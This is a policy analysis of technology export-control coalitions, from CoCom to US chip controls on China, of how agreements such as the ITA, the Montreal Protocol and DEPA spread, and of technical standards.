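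ChinaTalk concludes that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". CoCom did last, and Soviet computing stayed years behind. But Soviet industry also performed poorly in many areas that were not embargoed, so it is hard to estimate how much of the computing lag CoCom caused. The Soviet Union also copied IBM's computers as a partial substitute, which kept it dependent on designs that the West had already replaced.

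### Suppliers of nuclear and missile technology

Rivals can also cooperate to deny technology to other states. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and published common export guidelines in 1978. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Neither superpower wanted more states to have nuclear weapons, so they could agree on which exports to control while their own arms race continued.

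In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was formed in response to an Indian nuclear test, made it a central rule that buyers must accept international inspection of all their nuclear sites. India, which was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, refused. In September 2008 the members gave India a waiver for reasons that had little to do with nuclear exports. The Bush administration had pressed hard for it because it wanted closer ties with Delhi, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to give way. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it, and China has since blocked India from joining the group.

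The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 waiver for India made the group's rules less stable, because other states could see that a large enough market and influential friends could earn an exemption. The group survived. India had built its own reactors and bombs during 34 years of restrictions, which slowed its civil programme by leaving it short of uranium but did not stop its military one.

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 states founded in 1987, are expected to refuse nearly all sales of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, though each decides on its own exports. Argentina gave up its Condor II missile under American pressure and then joined. North Korea, which never joined, sold missiles to Iran and Pakistan. A supplier outside the coalition can undo much of what the members achieve, particularly when the technology is decades old.

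### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, deliberately included Russia, though China is not a member. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1993 to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology, and that CoCom's members began designing the new body that November. Admitting Russia, a former CoCom target, made the new body weaker than CoCom. Members cannot veto one another's exports, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which adds that Russia has treated exchanges of information as a chance to gather intelligence.

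Changes to the control lists, however, need every member's consent. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks arms and arms control, Russia has vetoed several additions since its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, leading the EU and a growing number of states to adopt the controls themselves. SIPRI also notes that the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, is the only one of the four main export control regimes that does not include Russia, and that it strongly condemned the invasion. The other three cannot easily remove Russia. Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member and, according to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), Russia would hardly vote for its own removal.

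Governments can get around Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement by copying the blocked controls into national law. In September 2024 the United States created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls on certain emerging technologies. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counted eleven like-minded countries that had adopted or announced such controls, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia. The exception works like a small club, because a government that matches the American list spares its companies the paperwork. EU trade chief Valdis Dombrovskis backed a plan to put the blocked controls into EU law, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024).

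This solves the members' immediate problem but makes the rules somewhat less stable. Exporters used to find most of the rules in one list. Now they have to compare a dozen national lists, which match only as long as each government keeps them aligned. Wassenaar still meets. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, at its December 2025 plenary it updated guidelines for companies, reviewed membership applications and chose its next chairs.

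### The chip controls

In October 2022 the United States, acting alone, restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips, items for supercomputers and some chipmaking equipment, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* sets out. Chinese factories could still buy Dutch and Japanese machines. Under American pressure, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced DUV machines that September, and neither government named China in its rules.

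Chinese buyers used the interval and the remaining gaps to stock up. China accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2024. The Dutch government began requiring its own licences for two older models in September 2024, after the United States had claimed the right to control them.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, tightened Washington's own rules. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the amendments would achieve the aims of the first rule more effectively. In December 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools. It also wrote new "foreign direct product" rules, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with the help of American technology. The bureau exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own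 controls, from the rules on tools, but it did not exempt South Korea.

From then on, American policy changed direction repeatedly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and the most advanced models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the system as rewarding destinations that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration dropped it that May, two days before most of its requirements would have taken effect. Nvidia had designed another chip, the H20, to comply with earlier export controls, but the administration stopped its sale to China in April and allowed it again in July.

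In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further and replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some more powerful chips. The conditions in the Federal Register capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller shipped to American users. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter. It stopped these sales in November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

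The same month, Washington restricted the rental of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. These five states face the restriction because goods and services might pass through them, even though they belong to no coalition against the United States. This gives hedging states a reason to doubt any supply that Washington can cut off.

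### The quarrel with the Netherlands

American legislators want the allies to go further. The MATCH Act, a bill from April 2026, would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to China and servicing of those already there, and give allies 150 days to bring their controls into line, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). If they failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions on its own authority. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The servicing ban would matter as much as the sales ban, since these machines need regular maintenance from their maker.

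In late November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that his country must make its own export-control decisions, and in early December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports all three statements. The outlet belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has an obvious interest in publicising the dispute, but European governments made the same objections in 1982.

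In 1982 the Europeans did not want to restrict the trade at all, whereas the Dutch already restrict it and object to the extent and the method. Washington also has more leverage over ASML than it had over the turbine makers, because ASML relies on American parts. The Netherlands will probably stay in the coalition whether or not the bill passes, but a member that stays because it has no good alternative has little reason to look hard for smugglers.

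### China's counter-controls

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and weapons. It holds this chokepoint alone and needs no coalition to use it.

China has answered several American measures with controls of its own. The day after the United States announced controls on memory chips and chipmaking tools in December 2024, China generally prohibited exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these materials. In April 2025, during a fight over tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. That September, the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Within two weeks, China announced much wider rare-earth controls, which for the first time covered products made abroad with Chinese materials. Global Rift's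 *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States has long controlled semiconductors in this way.

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the ownership rule for the same period. On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause, but only until 10 January. The licences for the first seven elements, including two needed for high-performance magnets, stayed in force throughout.

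The truce has held despite a new dispute. China's foreign ministry called the American rule on rented chips "typical economic coercion" and promised to protect the country's interests. But on 24 November, five days after the rule took effect, China extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until late January, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in Global Times, another state outlet. China kept a ban on sales to the American military.

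Two states that can hurt each other in this way have a reason to hold back, which helps great-power stability somewhat. But a truce that lasts two months at a time makes it hard for companies to plan, and each side is trying to end its dependence on the other. The US-led coalition Pax Silica is partly an attempt to do so. A side that succeeds will no longer have this reason for restraint.

### What the controls have done to Chinese computing

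Satellite pictures give one measure of the effect. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. They estimated the site's electrical capacity by counting the cooling units on its buildings, then used figures for Huawei's chip sales to work out what was inside. Their estimate is about 81,000 "H100 equivalents", a unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2022. That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI, in *Huawei Horinger* (2026), expects the site to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

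National output is a better guide than one site. Epoch AI, the research group that made both estimates, also compared Huawei's production with Nvidia's.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and even that depends on foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips will contain stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output until 2028. Horinger, China's showpiece of self-reliance, is filled mostly with Ascend 910C chips, and a teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC of Taiwan and memory from South Korea, components that the coalition meant to withhold.

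Only some of the gap these figures measure comes from the controls, since Nvidia was already far ahead before 2022. Still, Epoch AI traces Huawei's two main bottlenecks, memory and transistor density, to things China cannot freely buy. It does not expect China to make its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

Chinese AI models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. The best Chinese models trail the leading American ones by about three to six months, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that summarises reporting by The Information. One reason is that Chinese laboratories have not had to rely on Chinese chips. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, China can remotely use foreign computing power equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026, more than Huawei will produce all year.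 Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, got most of its access to Nvidia chips this way and has now scrapped a $150 million deal for capacity in Indonesia.

Chinese developers have also trained their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. In October researchers at DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, estimated that the gap could widen to nine months if American companies blocked distillation completely. So the coalition's controls have put China years behind in hardware, but its models are only months behind.

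### Buying time, or building a rival

Defenders of denial say it buys time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The arithmetic is plausible, because an H200 is about as fast as an H100 and three million of them would equal more than three years of Huawei's current output. The article also claims that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's level even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, under which a 26-fold increase would match all of Nvidia's 2026 shipments.

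Critics reply that the pressure speeds up the creation of a separate Chinese supply chain. Chinese experts argue this in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), and a dispute between two American allies supports it. After Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own suppliers (Liu, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, 2026). The comparison is limited, though, because chemicals are far easier to replace than lithography machines.

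Chinese companies have begun replacing foreign chips with domestic ones. Huawei is on course to make nearly twice as many chips as last year, and it is switching from TSMC's dies to those of SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. Beijing has also been blocking imports of Nvidia's chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. China had wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, so it would probably have built one anyway, but more slowly.

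The argument conflates two policies with different effects. Refusing to sell China chips helps Huawei by giving it a captive market, while refusing to sell the machines and memory needed to make chips stops Huawei from serving that market. Critics are mostly right about the first policy, and defenders have good evidence for the second. This suggests controlling tools strictly and selling some finished chips, which was roughly the American policy in January 2026. The drawbacks are that, by CFR's figures, even a few years of such sales could outweigh everything Huawei makes, and that China may no longer be willing to buy.

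A separate supply chain would divide the world most sharply if other countries had to choose between it and the existing one. They do not face that choice yet, because Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad while demand in China exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). For now, the controls separate China from the rest of the market without giving other countries a second supplier.

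The evidence that denial restrains a rival is weaker than the evidence that it delays one. China suspended its rare-earth controls when the United States suspended a rule of its own, but that was a bargain between equals and could have happened without a coalition. The delay is useful only to a government that has a plan for it. If the aim is to stay ahead in AI models, the lead is small, at three to nine months, and much of it now depends on how well a few American companies guard their models' answers. If the aim is to limit how much computing power China can use, the lead is several years and should last until China can build its own lithography machines.

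## Coalitions that admit newcomers and spread their rules

The founders of some technology agreements want every state to join eventually, whereas an export-control coalition works only while some states stay outside it. In 1996 a group of WTO members agreed to drop their tariffs on computers, chips and chipmaking equipment, the kinds of goods that the United States and its allies now keep from China. Eighty-four members take part today. Some officials are counting on similar growth when they say that a few governments can begin setting rules for AI and let the rest follow. Such growth mainly helps rule stability, since a state that adopts existing rules is less likely to write its own.

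### How a small agreement can grow

Founders first need a critical mass, meaning enough members to make the agreement worthwhile even if nobody else joins. Suppose some countries cut their tariffs on a product for all exporters, including those from countries outside the group. If the group accounts for 90% of world trade in the product, little of the benefit goes to countries that cut nothing. If it accounts for only half, most parliaments will ask why they should open their markets to outsiders who offer nothing in return. Founders can therefore make the agreement take effect only when enough others have accepted it.

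A coalition's growth then depends on how easily outsiders can join and what happens to those that don't. Accession is open if any state can join by accepting the existing rules, while stricter procedures require applicants to satisfy the members first. Members can also extend their benefits to outsiders, which in the WTO is called most-favoured-nation treatment, keep them to themselves, or even penalise outsiders. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note on the planned plastics treaty, recommends trade restrictions to get states to join and to stop non-members from free-riding on members' efforts. Outsiders that already receive the benefits have little to complain about but also little reason to join.

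### Building blocks, stumbling blocks and dominoes

In 1991 the economist Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether trade blocs "more readily serve as building blocks of, rather than stumbling blocks to" free trade across GATT, the WTO's predecessor. *Big-Think Regionalism* (Baldwin 2008) surveys the debate that followed. Larry Summers argued that reasonable regional deals were as likely to speed up general tariff cuts as to slow them down. Bhagwati came to disagree. In a 2008 book he compared such deals to termites and argued that they make global agreements harder to reach, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR’s Jagdish Bhagwati Argues Against Preferential Trade Agreements in New Book*.

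Baldwin thought Summers was closer to the truth, because GATT's members completed a very ambitious round of global talks in 1994 while regional deals were multiplying. The timing doesn't prove much, since the talks might have ended sooner without those deals. *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization* found in detailed American tariff data that the country's preferential agreements directly held back the tariff cuts it made for everyone. One likely reason is that a general cut reduces the value of the privileges a country has already given its partners.

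The two findings are compatible, because a deal can make its members less keen on general tariff cuts and outsiders keener. Suppose a product sells for 100 in a country with a tariff of 10, so foreign suppliers keep 90. The country drops the tariff for one supplier, and the extra imports push the price down to 96. The favoured supplier now keeps 96, but a competitor that still pays the tariff keeps only 86. Baldwin's survey treats this loss to outsiders as almost as certain as the gain to the favoured exporters.

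Baldwin (2006) used a "domino effect" to help explain how regional trade deals could grow into a multilateral system. Exporters outside a bloc are at a disadvantage in its market, so they press their government to join. Each new member enlarges that market, so governments that had good reasons to stay out start to reconsider.

An invented example with ten states shows how much a club's growth can depend on the number of founders. Each outsider loses 2 for every member of the club. Three states found it, and the other seven would lose 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17 by joining. With three members, an outsider loses 6, so the state that would lose only 5 by joining comes in. Outsiders then lose 8, so the next state joins, and this continues until all ten are members. If one founder pulls out at the beginning, outsiders lose only 4 and nobody joins. Growth can also stop halfway. If the fourth joiner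 would lose 14 instead of 11, the club stops at six members, because outsiders then lose 12 and each would lose at least 13 by joining.

VoxEU's *Contagious FTAs* lists other explanations for the spread of trade deals, including simple imitation, the spread of democracy and shocks such as the break-up of the Soviet Union. Unlike imitation, the domino argument implies that the states selling most to a bloc should react first, which researchers can test. But it implies only that outsiders will sign deals they used to avoid. If the bloc won't admit them, they may sign with each other, so the pressure that could have enlarged the bloc may create a second one instead.

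### The Information Technology Agreement

The Information Technology Agreement (ITA) was open to any WTO member, but it would go ahead only if participants with about 90% of world trade in the products had accepted by April 1997. Its founders already accounted for "well over 80 per cent" of that trade, according to the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996). The WTO's *Agreement on the Implementation of the Ministerial Declaration on Trade* (1997) records that by the deadline they had approved 25 national schedules of tariff cuts, covering more than 92% of the trade. The timetable cut most tariffs to zero in equal steps by 2000. Each participant wrote the cuts into its own WTO commitments and gave them to every member, so nobody outside the group had grounds to veto them.

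The WTO's archived page *Information Technology Agreement* reports that the agreement's membership grew from 29, counting each EU country separately, to 70, with about 97% of trade in information technology products. The WTO's *Panama submits request to join Expansion of the Information Technology Agreement* (2026) puts current membership at 84 and adds that all 166 WTO members get duty-free access to the participants' markets. The last 14 members to join can have added only a little trade.

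The domino argument cannot explain this growth, because outsiders had nothing to lose by staying out. Some joined for domestic reasons, since a tariff on computers raises costs for a country's own businesses. Panama, already in the original agreement, applied in October 2026 to join its 2015 expansion and spoke of modernising its economy and sending a good signal to investors. China, by contrast, joined in 2003 because it had promised to when it entered the WTO, a much bigger group whose members could ask for something in return for admission.

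Wide membership made the rules harder to update. Adding products requires consensus among the participants. The expansion to 201 more products came almost two decades after the original deal, as a separate agreement that only 56 members have joined. Participants still disagree about how to classify some products from 1996, and several have complained about Egypt's extra 10% duty on mobile phones. Even so, computer sellers face far more predictable tariffs than they did before 1997. The ITA has done much less for great-power stability, because it covers import duties and lets governments refuse to export the same goods. In May 2025 the participants agreed to study how the agreement could help AI develop, according to the WTO's *Members seek to broaden ITA participation, examine links with AI and e-commerce*.

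### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It too could take effect only after enough states had ratified it, in this case at least eleven that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals.

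The members then agreed to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members, and later imports of products containing them. Brack, who studied these trade rules, explains that an outsider could escape the bans by following the same phase-out schedule and submitting data to prove it. The penalty therefore applied to states that kept using the chemicals, whether or not they objected to treaties. Negotiators later disagreed about whether the main aim had been to get states to join or to stop factories moving to countries without controls.

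These bans were much narrower than the tariff on all imports that brought outsiders into Nordhaus's simulated climate club. They threatened countries that wanted to export refrigerators, but posed little threat to a country that made no CFCs and bought few products containing them. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* calls the trade ban a "stick" and credits it with removing the competitive advantage of staying out. The council has an interest in this reading because it wants future climate agreements to use trade in the same way.

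Poorer states also got help. Gallagher's legal history of the Protocol's early years covers the special concessions to developing countries, which included ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members added a fund to pay the costs of switching, with $160 million for the first three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. This suggests that money mattered to the two most important holdouts, although the trade restrictions were also tightening at the time.

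The Protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the UN. They have ended nearly all production of CFCs, despite an active black market in the 1990s. But the Protocol had an easier start than its reputation suggests. According to a 1997 case study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the United States had banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, nine years before the treaty. Chemical companies also soon had substitutes to sell. Barrett's models would predict wide membership once the commitment had become this cheap.

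### The e-commerce agreement

The founders of the WTO's agreement on electronic commerce needed permission from states that did not want to join. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) lists China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom among the participants, but not the United States or India. The participants account for about 70% of world trade, according to *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026) from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade.

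One of the agreement's main rules prohibits customs duties on electronic transmissions between people in member countries. It still lacks the consensus it needs to enter WTO law. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States said the WTO's director-general had no authority to receive governments' ratifications, and the EU said she did.

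The participants are going ahead anyway. Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the target. Switzerland, a participant, is consulting the public on the agreement until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, 2026, in *WTO*).

India's resistance may be weakening. In September 2026 it circulated principles for "guardrails" on agreements among only some WTO members, days after a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies called for ways to bring such agreements into WTO law. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) quotes the trade journalist Chris Horseman, who thinks India is under pressure because it sees itself as the defender of developing countries, and 94 of them support the investment agreement that it blocked in March. This pressure resembles that in the domino argument, except that India would lose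 standing instead of sales. Experts disagree about whether India has changed its position or just wants to look more conciliatory.

The agreement may also have become more attractive by accident. The WTO-wide ban on digital duties had protected outsiders as well for 28 years, but ministers failed to extend it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). Under the domino argument, a wave of applications should follow if the participants start charging duties on outsiders' downloads and films. If they don't, this part of the agreement gives nobody a reason to join.

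### The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement

Singapore, Chile and New Zealand founded the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which covers digital trade, data flows and newer subjects such as AI. South Korea joined in May 2024 and Costa Rica in September 2026. Eight more economies have applied, including Canada, Thailand and China, according to the Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry's page *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)*. Economists would call DEPA unstable because outsiders still want to join, but it shows no other sign of instability.

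The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) is still growing slowly because its members examine every applicant. The *Overview of the DEPA* from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade describes the agreement as open to economies that meet its "high standards and intent". Costa Rica became a member twenty months after its formal invitation. China applied in November 2021, and its negotiators met the members for the fifth time in May 2024, according to China's Ministry of Commerce (2024). In May 2026, the financial news service Zhitongcaijing (2026) reported that ministers were still discussing unresolved issues and had told their officials to work faster.

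China Policy's *Working group launched on DEPA accession* predicted in 2022 that China's data localisation rules, which make companies store certain data inside the country, would hinder its accession to DEPA. The members could relax their standards for China, which would make DEPA far more important but its rules less demanding. They could also insist on their standards, but they have little leverage. The three founders produce roughly 1% of the world's output, so China loses very little by waiting.

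### The two cybercrime conventions

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime opened for signature in 2001. Its parties must outlaw offences such as hacking and help each other obtain electronic evidence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drafted it with Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States. Other states can join if all the existing parties agree to invite them. The convention has 82 parties, and another 15 states have signed it or been invited to join, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

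Far more states have adopted the convention's rules than have joined it. The Council of Europe estimated that by December 2025 about 134 states had criminal laws matching most of the convention's provisions. Many would probably have outlawed hacking anyway, so the figure overstates the convention's influence. Any government may use the text as a model law, but only parties can use the Council of Europe's legal framework for cooperating with one another.

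Russia, China and India never joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Russia objected to a clause on access to data stored in other countries, and India objected to joining a treaty it had not helped draft. EU governments consistently opposed Russian attempts to replace the convention, according to EU Cyber Direct, a research project on the EU's cyber diplomacy. Although they could keep Russia's ideas out of the Budapest text, they could not keep them off the agenda of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority and voted in 2019 to start negotiating a separate convention.

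The assembly adopted the new convention in December 2024, and 71 states and the EU signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, according to the United Nations. The convention needs 40 parties to take effect, says UNODC, the UN's crime office, but Viet Nam was only the third state to ratify it, in April 2026, according to Việt Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*.

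The Budapest and UN cybercrime conventions overlap heavily, so having two treaties on one subject does not necessarily mean fragmentation. Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* found that the UN text largely copies Budapest's definitions, although its scope is broader. Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists Australia, Austria and Belgium, all parties to Budapest, among the signatories. Neither convention has an exclusivity rule. The states that refused to join Budapest helped write a UN treaty that contains many of its rules.

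### What separates the agreements that spread from those that stalled

| Agreement | Founders | Entry rule | Treatment of outsiders | Growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITA (1996) | Over 80% of trade in the products | Any WTO member that makes the tariff cuts | Same duty-free access as members | 29 to 84 | Nearly all trade in the original products |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Main producers and users of CFCs | Any state | Trade bans, unless they comply | To 198 | Universal |
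| E-commerce agreement (2026) | About 70% of world trade | Any WTO member | No protection from digital duties | 67 so far | Outside WTO law and not yet in force |
| DEPA (2020) | About 1% of world output | Applicants must satisfy the members | No share in members' commitments | 3 to 5, with 8 applicants | Growing slowly |
| Budapest Convention (2001) | European states and four others | Unanimous invitation | Free to copy the rules, but no treaty cooperation | To 82 | Widely copied, then joined by a UN treaty |

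The ITA and the Protocol both spread, although the ITA's members gave outsiders the full benefits and the Protocol's members punished them, so the treatment of outsiders does not explain the pattern. In both cases, the founders controlled most of the relevant market. That helped, but it cannot be enough, because the e-commerce and Budapest groups were not small either.

The kind of sacrifice seems to matter more. Joining the ITA costs a government some tariff revenue, and joining the Protocol meant paying for new refrigerants. Other states can compensate a government for such costs, but it is much harder to compensate China for giving up control over where its citizens' data is stored, or Russia for letting foreign police access data on its territory. Also, no opponent could stop the founders of the ITA or the Protocol from going ahead, whereas India alone could keep the e-commerce agreement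 out of WTO law.

Age accounts for some of the difference. The e-commerce agreement is less than a year old, so having fewer members than a treaty from 1987 does not make it a failure. DEPA is a fairer comparison because it has had six years to grow. It has gained two members in that time, while the ITA more than doubled its membership within about twelve years.

An AI coalition could reach a critical mass quite easily if it measured its share by computing power, because American companies design far more advanced chips than Chinese companies do. But the founders of the Information Technology Agreement (ITA) could ignore the last 10% of trade because free riders did them little harm. If a tenth of the world's computing power is enough to cause the harm the coalition exists to prevent, a 90% threshold is too low.

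### The trouble with learning from successes

The ITA and the Montreal Protocol are well known because they worked, so they are not a representative sample. The OECD's *Trade Measures in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* has the same problem. It examines three treaties with trade restrictions, on ozone, endangered species and hazardous waste, and describes all three as "universally subscribed", which is an overstatement because the United States never ratified the one on waste. Since nearly every country joined these treaties, studying them cannot show how often trade restrictions fail to attract members.

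At least one attempt to use the ITA's design failed. In 2014 a group of WTO members began negotiating to remove tariffs on environmental goods, such as solar panels and wind turbines, and planned to extend the cuts to all WTO members once the group reached a critical mass. The group grew to 46 members, including the United States, the EU and China, but the talks collapsed in December 2016 over which products to cover.

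Five cases are also too few to separate the effects of powerful founders, low compliance costs, payments and the absence of vetoes, especially since the Montreal Protocol had all four. The two successes show that a small agreement can become almost universal, and they cast doubt on whether harsh treatment of outsiders is necessary. They don't show how likely this is to happen, and an AI coalition whose rules involve data or national security would resemble the slower cases more than the famous ones.

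## Technical standards that unify or divide markets

A phone bought in Shanghai works in London because its maker and the British networks follow the same 4G and 5G specifications. Company engineers wrote most of these, including engineers from Huawei, whose equipment Britain has ordered out of its 5G networks. Standards matter mainly for rule stability, because a firm that can follow one standard everywhere can design its product once. They are much weaker evidence about great-power stability, since the United States and China settled on the same 5G standard during a trade war.

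### How a standard is made

A technical standard is a specification that lets different companies' products work together, or lets buyers check them against the same requirements. Usually a company or a national body proposes a topic, engineers on a committee argue over drafts until few of them still object, and the members vote. In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), each country's standards body has one vote. In 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks, companies take part directly. Companies have a strong reason to send people because they can collect royalties from everyone who uses the standard if it includes a technique they have patented.

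Companies can generally ignore a standard unless a law refers to it. The EU links the two through a formal process in which its executive, the Commission, asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for a particular law. The Commission says it then checks whether the result matches the law and, if so, lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can still prove compliance in another way, but few will want the extra work.

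### A game with two standards

Many technologies have a network effect, meaning each user gains when more people use compatible products. Prices also fall faster when manufacturers can make one product for everybody. An analyst quoted in IT World Canada's *Despite shelving WAPI, China stands firm on chip tax* made this point about economies of scale when China considered requiring its own version of Wi-Fi in 2004.

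Suppose that camp A has 60% of the world's users of some device and camp B has 40%. Each camp has its own standard, and every user gets one point for each 1% of the world's users on the same standard. With two standards, A's users get 60 points each and B's get 40. With one standard, everyone gets 100, minus a deduction for those who had to switch. That deduction can reflect new equipment, royalties and the fear that the other camp will spy through the technology or cut off supplies.

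| Cost of moving to A's standard | Net gain if one B user moves alone | Net gain to each B user if all move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (a software update) | +10 | +50 | One standard |
| 30 (new equipment) | −10 | +30 | Two standards, unless B's users move together |
| 70 (new equipment and security fears) | −50 | −10 | Two standards |

When moving costs 30, everyone would be better off with one standard, but no user in B wants to go first. A standards body can help by getting them to move together. A few large buyers can also start the shift, because once more than an eighth of B's users have moved, the rest gain by following.

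When the cost is 70, B's users would rather stay where they are even if they could all move together. A's users would gain 40 points each from the merger, so in principle they could pay B's users to accept it. Payment works well when B's users are worried about the cost of equipment, but badly when they fear spying, because being paid doesn't remove that fear.

B can hold out only because its home market is large. If B had 5% of the world's users instead of 40%, a user moving alone would gain 90 points before costs, and so would move even at a cost of 70.

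The market would unify if A's users moved to B's standard or B's users moved to A's. But the side that moves would bear the burden of switching, so each camp can sincerely want a single world standard and still insist on its own.

The game leaves out devices that support both standards. If adding a second standard to a device is cheap, B's users can reach the whole market without giving anything up, so having two standards costs a little money but does not divide the market.

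### From rival 3G systems to one 4G

In the 1990s the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, tried to get the world to agree on one standard for third-generation (3G) mobile networks, but it eventually approved several. *Overview of Global Standardization of IMT-2000 and Its Evolution* (Fukuda, Noda and Higuchi, 2002) describes the goal as a unified standard that would let people use their phones anywhere.

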